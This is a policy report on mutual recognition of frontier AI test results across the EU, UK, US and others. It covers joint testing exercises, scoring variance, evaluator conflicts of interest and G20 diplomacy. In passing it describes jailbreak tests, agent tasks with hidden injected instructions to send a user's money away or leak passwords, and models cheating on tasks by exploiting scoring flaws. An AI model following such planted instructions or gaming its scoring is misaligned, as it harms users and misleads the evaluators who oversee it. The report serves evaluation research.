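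Google has kept a single document, its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets capability limits for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and AI research and misalignment. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organization GovAI welcomes that Google, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, apparently did not write a separate framework for the two laws. The post also criticizes Google for not saying when or how it would involve outside experts. That matters for the EU, where an outside evaluation is usually necessary.

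A regulator that wanted to reuse Google's results would also need to know about Google's competitors. When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If rival models are just as capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that its release probably adds little risk. The same score could therefore lead to a different decision six months later, even if neither the model nor the law had changed.

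These documents show that companies see one programme as enough for California and the EU, but not that regulators agree. OpenAI's framework names only those two regimes, so it is weaker evidence about South Korea and no evidence about the Chinese filing.

The companies disagree most about manipulation, which the EU requires them to assess and the American states do not. Anthropic tested how well a version of its model without safeguards could run an influence campaign. The result fell within the range for the second tier of its manipulation scale, but Anthropic called it inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The Code requires measurable tiers for this danger, and OpenAI's public framework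 gives none, although the fuller version may. The AI Office could therefore receive a test score that is hard to interpret from Anthropic and a plan for monitoring after release from OpenAI, even though both companies signed the same Code.

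## Whether different testers get the same result from the same model

A government that accepts a foreign test result assumes that its own testers would have gotten a similar result. The best public evidence comes from the Network, whose members have tested models together three times. In the first exercise, three institutes gave the same model the same set of mathematics problems, and their scores differed by up to 6.5 points. They removed most of that gap by comparing their code. On a reading test, the gap was more than nine points, and it remained because the institutes had prompted the model differently.

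### From parallel tests to joint exercises

For their first joint tests, the American and British institutes evaluated an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024, and they shared results that November. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), they ran "separate but complementary tests" of biological, cyber, software and safety capabilities. On biology, apparently only the American results appeared. The two institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 that year. Dividing the work saves time, but it cannot show whether two testers would agree, because each tests something different.

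The Network first met in San Francisco that same week. Its mission statement, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) in *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, says that members planned to develop common testing practices. These might include joint exercises and "sharing results from domestic evaluations, as appropriate". Each government could therefore choose what to share, and none promised to accept another's results.

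The exercises coincided with the Network's meetings in San Francisco, Paris (February 2025) and Vancouver (July 2025), according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The American institute, now CAISI, helped run the first but is not listed as a participant in the other two. This is a serious gap because many of the leading models are American and CAISI tests some of them before release. The Network does not appear to have held a fourth exercise.

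| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Tasks | How testers scored them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | School mathematics and reading; a test in 14 languages, run only by the Americans | Software compared answers with a key |
| February 2025 | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | An AI judge and human readers, whose view prevailed |
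| July 2025, leaks and fraud | Singapore; France and South Korea tried variations | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Two AI judges and human readers, whose view prevailed |
| July 2025, cyberattacks | United Kingdom, EU AI Office, Australia | Two unnamed open-weight models | 119 hacking puzzles, ten attempts at each | Whether the model found a hidden piece of text |

### Three institutes and one model

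Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the clearest comparison of testers. The institutes chose public tests on which the best models already scored near the maximum, because they wanted to learn about testing rather than about Llama, the model they tested.

On the mathematics problems, Singapore's score was 89.9%, Britain's 94.8% and America's 96.4%, although Singapore and the United States had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The teams shared their code and logs and found that the scores differed because their software picked out the model's final answer in different ways and set different limits on how much text the model could write. A model that reaches the length limit before stating its answer gets no credit, even if its reasoning is sound. After the teams corrected the code, Singapore's score rose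 to 96.2%.

The reading test includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether a model will make up an answer. The institutes chose different ways of prompting for this test.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | None | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

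If a law had imposed a duty on any model that scored above 80, the American result would have triggered it and the other two would not have, though nobody had made a mistake. The American and British scores were 9.4 points apart, more than twenty times either margin of error. The margins did not reflect this gap because they usually cover only chance variation within one tester's own results. A regulator that had read only the British report would have thought the true figure was close to 73.

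When testers get different results for a dangerous ability, regulators could use the highest valid score. That score shows what the model can do for someone who prompts it well, and a lower score from another tester does not disprove that ability.

The mathematics result is encouraging for mutual recognition, since the institutes found the cause of their disagreement and largely removed it. But this was easier because their experts met every week, the questions were public, and anyone could download the model. If the questions had been classified, the institutes might not have been able to exchange the logs that explained the difference.

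### Who decides whether an answer is harmful

In February 2025 the Network tried a harder test than mathematics problems, which have one right answer. It asked two models for help with crimes, breaches of privacy and copyright violations, and tried to trick them into ignoring their rules (known as jailbreaking). Singapore, Japan and Britain led the work, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that human readers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average across the languages tested, and 73.7% of the other's. Results were usually slightly worse in languages other than English, and both models were weakest against jailbreaking.

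The scores depended on whether the AI judge or the human readers marked the answers. The two disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, and on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the AI judge accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave the harmful help.

In the Japanese team's data, human readers found 81 of 400 answers from one model unacceptable. The AI judge caught 41 of these and accepted the other 40. An institute that relied on the AI judge would have reported that about 90% of the answers were acceptable, while one that relied on human readers would have reported about 80%.

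Human readers are also an imperfect standard. South Korea's four reviewers disagreed significantly in several cases, and sometimes a reviewer changed their mind on a second reading. The Japanese team pointed out that readers could see the AI judge's verdict before giving their own. The organizers separated the human and AI verdicts in the next exercise.

National law can also change the right answer. A Canadian reader noted that the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired in Canada in 2016, so a prompt meant to test for copyright violations did not describe a violation there. Translation caused a similar problem. One prompt asked the model to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for "copy", which made the request sound innocent. These problems should be smaller for biological weapons, since every government in the Network would regard help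 with making one as harmful.

Japan and Australia came closest to checking Singapore's results. They ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests independently, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. However, Vij and colleagues do not compare these scores with Singapore's in their findings. They say that repeated runs in English and Japanese were consistent enough to use a single run for the analysis, but give no figures for the variation.

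### What changed when the models could act

The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which are models that can use tools to carry out a task. In the strand on leaks and fraud, some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but included a trap. For example, an agent might have to read a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or post messages that included a password.

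*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other. The AI judges did worse at grading the agents than they had at grading ordinary conversations. Across the languages, they disagreed with human readers about 23% and 28% of the time, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, and they were usually more lenient. Each agent attempted each task only once in each language, so a difference of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks.

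These pass rates mix safety with competence. An agent could fail by doing something harmful, refusing a harmless task, or being unable to use its tools. When harmless tasks contained hidden instructions meant to trap them, both agents did better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team thought this was because the agents were worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A regulator that saw only the pass rate could not tell whether an agent was dangerous or just incompetent, or whether a good result would last.

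The cybersecurity strand used 40 difficult puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from the Intercode benchmark. In the basic test, each model attempted every puzzle ten times, for a total of 1,190 attempts. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

| What the institutes changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| The set of puzzles | The largest effect: in one comparison, the stronger model succeeded in about 67% of attempts on Intercode and 10% on Cybench |
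| Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is | One model's Intercode score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings; the other was less sensitive |
| The limit on how much text the model could process | Almost no extra successes when the institutes doubled it |
| The number of attempts | The uncertainty stopped shrinking after about five attempts |
| The wording of the instructions | No significant effect |
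| The tools available | A slight drop when the institutes removed one, since the models usually found a way around it |

Most of these choices made little difference, which is reassuring. But the models were weak by the standards of late 2026, and Seah and colleagues warn that a tight limit on text could hold back a more capable one. Recognition also depends heavily on the choice of puzzles, because two regulators could both require "a cyber test" and get success rates of 67% and 10% for the same model.

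Averages also hid variation between attempts, which might matter legally. On roughly half of the Intercode puzzles (39 of 79 for one model and 45 for the other), the model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. The imaginary regulators in Tokyo and Canberra, who counted attempts differently, would therefore get very different results for the same model.

Some failures were the testers' fault. One puzzle's instructions named a file that did not exist, and four of ten attempts failed as a result. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, although a better model could probably have worked around many of them. Such faults make a model look less dangerous than it is, and a foreign regulator could detect them from the logs but not from the score.

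Even this careful report misstates one of its own results. In their detailed analysis, Seah and colleagues show that higher temperatures hurt the model they call E and had little effect on F, but they reverse the two models in their key findings. UK AISI repeats the error in its summary, and a regulator who relied on that summary would adjust the settings for the wrong model.

This strand also does not show whether the London, Brussels and Canberra teams would have got the same score. The three teams ran a common basic test to make sure their set-ups were consistent, then each varied different settings. Seah and colleagues pool the results and do not compare the teams. So of the three exercises, only the 2024 one lets readers compare different institutes' scores for the same model on the same test.

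### The dangers that the exercises left out

None of the exercises tested models for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, escape from their operators' control, or the ability to manipulate large numbers of people. These are three of the four dangers that developers must always consider under the EU's Code of Practice. The fourth, cyberattacks, was tested only with puzzles, which are much simpler than a real network with people defending it. The fraud tasks partly resemble the theft and extortion that concern California, but they involved small crimes that the model was told to commit, either by a user or in a hidden instruction.

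The exercises on languages and on leaks and fraud also mainly tested whether models behaved safely. Many trigger evaluations instead measure what a model could do if someone got past its refusals. The exercises are therefore more like China's test of chatbot answers than the ability tests in the Code.

The exercises therefore provide no evidence about the tests that would save the most money if governments shared them. A human uplift study, for instance, could give different results by chance alone. Suppose 20% of people can plan a dangerous procedure with an internet search, and 35% can with the model's help. If a tester puts 50 volunteers in each group, the 15-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 17 points. One competent team might find no benefit and another a gain of 30 points. Institutes may have compared such studies privately, but the Network has not published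 a comparison.

### How one tester can get several scores

Even a single tester can get very different results from the same model. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (June 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated.

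To see why the scoring matters so much, suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a person about 20 hours. It solves 40 honestly, fails 30, and cheats on the other 30, perhaps by exploiting a flaw in the scoring software.

- If the tester counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 40%.
- If the tester leaves those attempts out, it is 57% (40 out of 70).
- If the tester counts them as successes, it is 70%.

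The first method puts the model's horizon below 20 hours, and the other two put it above.

If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of more than 40 hours, about one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would not need them at 11.3 hours but would at 71 or 270 hours. METR did not consider these figures robust, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) it called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A regulator would be unwise to set a limit above 16 hours until the tests improved.

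How to count a test on which the model cheated depends on the danger the law addresses. Such a test proves little about whether a model can do a week's worth of hacking, because the model did not do the work. But if the danger is loss of control, the cheating may be the most important result. Taking the highest score makes sense when testers differ only in skill, but it would be a mistake here unless the regulator knew that the successes were genuine.

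The harness can have a similar effect. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the information the model works with. If a law had imposed a duty at a score of 80%, a developer could have avoided it by choosing the standard harness.

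The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models from different companies, because the standard harness favours none of them. A regulator that wants to know what customers could do with the model would have good reason to use 99.9%, if customers can get the same features. The EU's Code supports this approach, because it requires testers to draw out at least as much ability as a likely attacker could. Under California's law, the choice depends on the developer's own framework.

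None of the five regimes sets a limit on either of these benchmarks. A government that wanted to set a limit on any test would also have to specify the harness and the scoring rules. Two governments with the same limit but different harnesses or scoring rules could make opposite decisions about the same model, and accepting each other's scores would hide the reason without resolving the disagreement.

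### What the institutes have agreed on

The Network now concentrates on problems like these. Its members agreed to a new mandate as well as a new name after meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. In February 2026 they published eight areas of agreement and some open questions, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Members agree that evaluators should:

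- decide what an evaluation is for before they design or run it
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- choose settings that suit the purpose, such as best possible performance or ordinary use
- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately, including how they elicited the model's abilities
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
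- give estimates of uncertainty and test under realistic conditions
- consider different languages and cultures.

Several items on this list would have helped in the joint exercises. Reading transcripts can reveal a missing file or a faulty answer-checker. Deciding on the purpose first would help a tester choose between ARC Prize's two harnesses. But the three institutes could not have used the list to settle which prompt to use on the reading test, since each could reasonably have said that its own prompt suited the purpose.

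The American government describes the agreement more cautiously. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls it a "preliminary consensus" and limits it to automated evaluations. NIST also says CAISI will use the Network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement. Other members may therefore wonder whether a method CAISI proposes is the most accurate or the one that best suits American companies.

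Three of the open questions bear on sharing results. Members had not settled what evaluators should disclose or keep secret. They thought report templates could be useful but disagreed about how flexible these should be, which makes Christoph's proposal for minimum contents harder to adopt. They were still debating whether to base each evaluation on a "risk model", an account of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. Without a risk model, two institutes could agree on a score but disagree about whether it mattered.

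In July 2026 the Network completed its first best-practice document, the guidance on automated tests. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's guidance on automated benchmarks, which was open for public comment as a draft early that year. According to UK AISI, the Network wrote its version mainly for third-party evaluators and added more specific advice, such as how to improve elicitation step by step. The Network's guidance also explains how to keep logs and find common bugs.

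The guidance distinguishes between obtaining answers and scoring them, which helps show how far it can make results comparable. If testers keep full logs, a second institute can score the same answers again by its own rules, without running the model. It could replace a lenient AI judge with human readers, count cheating as failure, or work out how many puzzles the model solved at least once in ten attempts. Rescoring would cost much less than a new test and remove many of the differences that come from scoring.

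A regulator cannot tell from logs what the model would have done with a better prompt or harness. Since the Network allows testers to adapt their prompts to the model, two institutes could follow its advice carefully and still end up nine points apart, as they did on the reading test. Each institute would explain in its report how it got its score, but a regulator would still have to decide which one to believe. For elicitation, then, the guidance mostly helps testers describe their results better. It also does not cover agents, where harnesses matter most, though members plan to work on agents next. Recognition would probably also require accreditation, because a tester that claims to follow the guidance may do so badly.

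Regulators could allow for the differences that remain. Suppose joint tests showed that two institutes using the same method usually scored within five points of each other. A regulator with a limit of 60% could accept the other institute's scores below 55% or above 65%, and order its own test only when a score fell in between. If the usual gap were ten points, it would have to retest everything between 50% and 70%, so recognition would avoid fewer tests. The Network could measure this gap by having several institutes run the same trigger evaluation on the same model and publishing each institute's score. So far, it has done this only for school mathematics and reading comprehension.

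## Who could set the standards, vouch for the testers and sign an agreement

Even if joint tests showed that two institutes' scores were usually within five points of each other, a regulator that wanted to rely on foreign results would need an agreed test method, a reason to trust whoever used it and, usually, an agreement between governments. None of these was finished in early December 2026. Standards bodies had mostly worked on other kinds of AI, evaluators were writing their own rules on conflicts of interest, and Britain was asking the G20 for an agreement that would probably not bind any regulator.

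### What formal standards cover

Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, a developer that follows a harmonized standard is presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission then lists them in the EU's Official Journal. Article 40 applies to general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems.

A harmonized standard for testing models could therefore achieve much of what a recognition agreement would. If a laboratory in Seoul tested a model by the European method, the developer could rely on the result in the EU without a treaty, unless the standard limited who could run the test.

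The main European effort is a joint committee on AI run by CEN and CENELEC, which write most European standards. In 2023 the Commission asked it for standards on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The standards cover topics including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. They could help a company that builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model, but they would not explain how to test whether the model can help make a biological weapon. The committee also missed its original deadline of April 2025.

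ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, also run a joint committee on AI. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organization should manage AI through policies, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews. A company can hire an auditor to certify that it follows the standard, but the auditor examines the organization and not the model, so two companies could hold the same certificate even if one had a far more dangerous model. The committee also has projects on testing AI systems, including red-teaming, which are closer to what regulators need. A general guide to red-teaming would still leave open which tasks to set and what score should cause alarm.

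The international committee's great advantage is its membership, which includes national standards bodies from the United States, China, Britain, South Korea and many EU countries. CEN and CENELEC can adopt its work as European standards, so an international test method could gain the legal effect of a European one, though this would take years.

### RAND's proposal for a European task force

Paskov and colleagues proposed a faster approach in their 2024 paper for RAND. They wanted a task force on evaluation standards that would uphold four criteria. It would sit inside the bodies that the EU AI Act created, so that it could keep revising its advice as the risks changed.

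| Criterion | What it requires | How a test can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result reflects the model's ability and not a fault in the test | A hacking puzzle refers to a file that does not exist |
| External validity | The result is a good guide to what happens outside the test | Nobody defends the simulated network, but real companies defend theirs |
| Reproducibility | Another team can repeat the test and get a similar result | Two teams' software picks out the model's final answer in different ways |
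| Portability | Other institutions can run the test on their own equipment | The test works only on the developer's computers |

The EU's Code of Practice, finished in 2025, calls for the first three but not for portability, which would help other governments most. A developer could therefore satisfy the Code with a rigorous test that no foreign institute could run. A regulator abroad would have to rely on the report or ask the developer to repeat the test while the regulator's experts watched.

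A task force of this kind could influence the AI Office, which decides whether a developer's tests are good enough, but it could not bind the British, Korean or Californian authorities. They might follow its methods anyway, since the largest developers would already be using them for the European market. Christoph makes this economic argument for a common report, and it works better for methods that are easy to copy.

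### What independent evaluators ask for

An agreed method is of little use if the tester has a reason to want a particular result. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organizations that test AI, has written a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Its main rule on independence is that the developer must not control the evaluator organizationally or financially. Evaluators must also disclose potential conflicts of interest. They publish a completed checklist with their reports, so a foreign regulator can at least see what they have declared.

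In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations responded on 18 September with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks all developers of the most advanced models to accept such evaluators on these terms:

- AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator, do no other significant business with it, and do not make its payment depend on what it finds.
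- Each company takes in several organizations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the access they had. A company may redact material only for a limited time and to protect interests such as privacy, security and intellectual property.
- Evaluators have protection against lawsuits and loss of funding if they reach unwelcome conclusions.
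- They get the same access as the company's own senior staff who assess risks.

Several of these terms would help a regulator in another country. Evaluators would control their own reports under the letter's terms, whereas OpenAI has the final say over what its system cards include from outside testers. If two evaluators used different elicitation methods on a model and got scores nine points apart, a regulator could read both explanations. The letter also calls for prompt, unfiltered communication with company boards and "other privileged oversight bodies", but does not specify whether a foreign regulator would count as one.

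The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency. Many others lead or work for organizations that test AI, such as METR, Transluce and FAR.AI. They know what access a good test requires, but their organizations would also gain work if companies agreed to the letter's terms. The letter does not present them as final. AI Evaluator Forum cites AEF-1 as one example of how to write down such conditions, which it wants standardized, codified and enforced.

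Embedded evaluators could reduce duplication, since one team with very good access could write a report for every regulator. But the team would probably work in California. If the US government again barred foreign nationals from using a new model, as it did in June 2026, a British or Korean member would have to leave.

### Gaps in the conflict-of-interest rules

The letter's call for independence depends on what counts as a conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 defines such conflicts too narrowly. He had criticized the forum's ties to the AI industry in November, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1, and he answered them in his December post.

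One objection is that AEF-1's employment question covers only current jobs. The checklist asks whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor, so an evaluator who left the developer last week, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Under a 48-month rule, a researcher who left OpenAI in September 2025 would have to disclose that connection until September 2029.

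In November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic. One of METR's evaluators had been talking to Anthropic about a job, but METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks, so METR told readers more than the question required. A less careful evaluator could have left the talks out and still answered truthfully.

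Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but does not bar the developer's rivals. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still has a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, only that AEF-1 would not forbid it. A rival's influence could make an evaluator too harsh, which might cause a regulator to delay a harmless model. The open letter is stricter because it rules out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, though it might still allow a small investment.

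Bak-Coleman finds further gaps in the treatment of relatives, friends and colleagues, and of donors who own stakes in AI companies. The most difficult problem is probably future access, because an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has an incentive to be lenient, and disclosure would not remove that incentive. The letter's protection against retaliation would help if a company sued or cut off funding, but it would be much harder to prove that a company had declined to invite an evaluator back because of a critical report.

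AEF-1's general requirement that evaluators clearly disclose relevant conflicts could cover a job offer or a recent employer, but it leaves the evaluator to decide what is relevant. A few more questions on the checklist would close much of this gap. They would not have to exclude anyone from a field with few experts, since many journals ask authors to declare past ties without refusing their work. American heart associations let members of their treatment guideline panels who have a relevant tie join the discussion, but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

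### Whether anyone accredits the testers

Evaluators fill in the AEF-1 checklist themselves. No public body appears to accredit evaluators of frontier models, which would require an assessor to check them. The EU's Code requires qualified outside evaluators but lets developers choose them, and proposals for accreditation in Britain and the EU had not yet produced a working scheme. Accreditation to certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001 would not fill the gap, because it shows that an auditor can check management procedures, not that the auditor can test models.

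National accreditation bodies already assess laboratories, commonly against ISO/IEC 17025, a general standard covering areas such as staff competence, equipment, records and the validity of methods. An assessor could apply most of it to an AI tester, but would also need to judge the tester's skill at elicitation.

An accreditation body could test each candidate by giving it 20 models, ten of them secretly trained to show a dangerous skill only when prompted well. A team that found the skill in nine of the ten, with no false alarms, would deserve more trust than one that found it in five. The body could share these results with foreign regulators without revealing any classified questions. It would need new models regularly, since testers would learn how the old ones hid the skill.

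Government institutes avoid some of the conflicts that worry Bak-Coleman. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, argues that UK AISI is a good choice because the state pays for it and it has no commercial conflicts. The column puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million, compared with $10 million for its American counterpart. But UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, including people who came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of them would also have to declare their past jobs under a rule on recent employment. State-funded evaluators don't need to please a customer, but they can still have past ties to AI companies or hope to work for one.

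### The agreements open to governments

Only a treaty or a change in domestic law could normally require a regulator to accept a foreign evaluation result. None of the main international routes open in late 2026 had created such a requirement.

| Route | Who is in | Who is out | Could it bind a regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact, proposed by Britain | The G20, including the United States, China, the EU, Britain and South Korea | Norway, Singapore and most smaller countries | Not by itself, since G20 declarations are political promises |
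| The Network | Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU and South Korea | China and India | No |
| Joint call led by Norway and Finland | 20 countries and the EU | The United States, China and Britain | No, it is a call to action |
| Partnership between Britain and Canada | Two governments | Everyone else | Only after a further agreement or new law |
| Dialogue between the United States and China | Two governments | Everyone else | No |
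| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed by China | China and governments that choose to join | Probably most of the G7 | Only if its members accepted such a duty |

### What Britain wants from the G20

Burnham hopes G20 leaders will agree on the Manchester Compact at their summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The compact's four principles are human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) stresses that the compact is a proposal and that Burnham is still seeking support for it.

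The principle on independent checks comes closest to addressing trigger evaluations. The wording from 10 Downing Street leaves open who chooses the experts, whether they must test the model themselves, and whether another government should accept their findings. A country could therefore support the principle and still order its own test of every model.

The technical standards that Britain has promised might answer some of these questions. UK AISI was to publish them for discussion before G20 leaders met in Miami in December 2026. They had not been published by 2 December, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), and Burnham's announcement did not say whether they would cover the recognition of test results. According to Politico's reporting, retold in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, Andrew Strait, who led work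 on societal resilience at UK AISI until August, does not expect fully formed standards, which he thinks would take years to develop.

UK AISI wrote to Burnham in November that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Standard's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This makes it risky to write a standard under which regulators would consider a model safe if it passed a fixed set of tests. A standard on what testers must record and report would be easier to defend, since it would remain useful when the tests changed.

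Politico reported that some people in the British government expect to proceed in two stages. The first would produce standards, many of them already under discussion or in development, that AI companies could largely police themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later and would probably meet resistance from the United States, China or both. The first stage might harmonize what companies do, but it would give a foreign regulator little reason to skip a test, because the companies would still be vouching for themselves.

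Companies have also backed ten broader principles on responsible AI. Executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others attended the launch at a Buckingham Palace reception on 4 December, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. One principle is that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design". But the principles were not meant to shape future regulation, as The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) points out, so they contain nothing for regulators to recognize.

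The timetable for the compact is short. Burnham has said November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards, but Politico expected no separate session on AI in Miami. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate for Britain at the G20, said officials usually settle the outline of a summit agreement at their first meeting, in December or January, and at another in March. A government that wanted a clause on test results would therefore have to propose it within about three months. An MP from Burnham's party called Britain's approach a mess and said Beijing and Washington had no idea what it wanted.

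Burnham wants common international principles before a British AI law, and Business Quarter reports that the government has set no timetable for the law. Until it passes one, Britain can offer other countries UK AISI's results but has no testing duty to waive in return.

### Whether Washington and Beijing have to take part

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs the United States and China to take part. The argument is strong for that purpose, because if the main danger is a system that nobody can control, an agreement that leaves out the countries with the leading developers would miss most of it.

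Recognition of test results is a narrower aim, and it depends much more on the United States than on China. China's absence would matter little at first, because its compulsory test could not replace a European one. But most of the models that other governments want to test come from American companies, and the US government has shown that it can delay access to them. Even American agreement at the G20 would not fully solve the problem, because a president's political promise would not oblige California to treat a British test as compliance with its law.

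Middle powers, meaning countries with some influence but less than the United States or China, could begin without either. Australia, Canada, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and others supported the joint call led by Norway and Finland, according to Chatham House. Britain has also been looking for such partners. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with countries such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She also said many other countries wanted to learn from UK AISI after it tested Anthropic's Mythos.

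India would be a useful addition because it belongs to the G20 but not to the Network. In a 3 December interview with the news agency ANI, carried by Asianet Newsable, Narayan said Britain would work with India and other countries on technical standards. He spoke about human control and security but did not promise that either country would accept the other's tests.

Burnham's offer of UK AISI's expertise to other countries may lead to recognition in practice sooner than any of these agreements. Suppose Norway asked the institute about a new model and then decided, on its advice, not to order a test. Norway would have relied on a British result without signing an agreement, and it could still order a test later.

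### Channels that China leads or shares

The Mint column predicted little progress on safety from Donald Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in September 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments did agree to a dialogue on AI, and that the American side announced a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel might let one government warn the other if a model escaped its test environment. Such warnings require much less trust than sharing evaluations, which could reveal how to attack a network or how advanced a country's models are. The dialogue also excludes the EU, whose law has the most detailed testing duties.

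China's own plan is broader. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. This could give countries outside the G7 and the Network a place to agree on test methods, but it could also lead to two sets of standards. Chan and Alden, writing for the London School of Economics' foreign policy think tank, warn that competing regimes led by the G7 and China could split standards and disrupt the supply of AI. A developer that sold to both groups would then have to test twice, even if the members of each group fully recognized one another's tests.

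Chinese-led work does not have to go that way. The World Internet Conference, for example, wants comparable evaluations. It reported in November 2026 that it had found arrangements for recognition and cross-border enforcement in fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined, or at most seven. The figure is hard to interpret because it combines recognition with enforcement, and a country might do only one. It might, for example, help a neighbour enforce a decision against a company without accepting the neighbour's test results.

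Chatham House sees a wider weakness in international bodies, which lack the power to enforce rules on AI and whose members disagree about how important it is. This weakness matters less for recognition than for most agreements, because the national regulator still enforces the rules. The AI Office could accept a Canadian test of a model's hacking ability and still fine the developer for inadequate safeguards. An international body would only have to enforce the promise not to demand the same test again, and a developer would be quick to complain if a government broke that promise.
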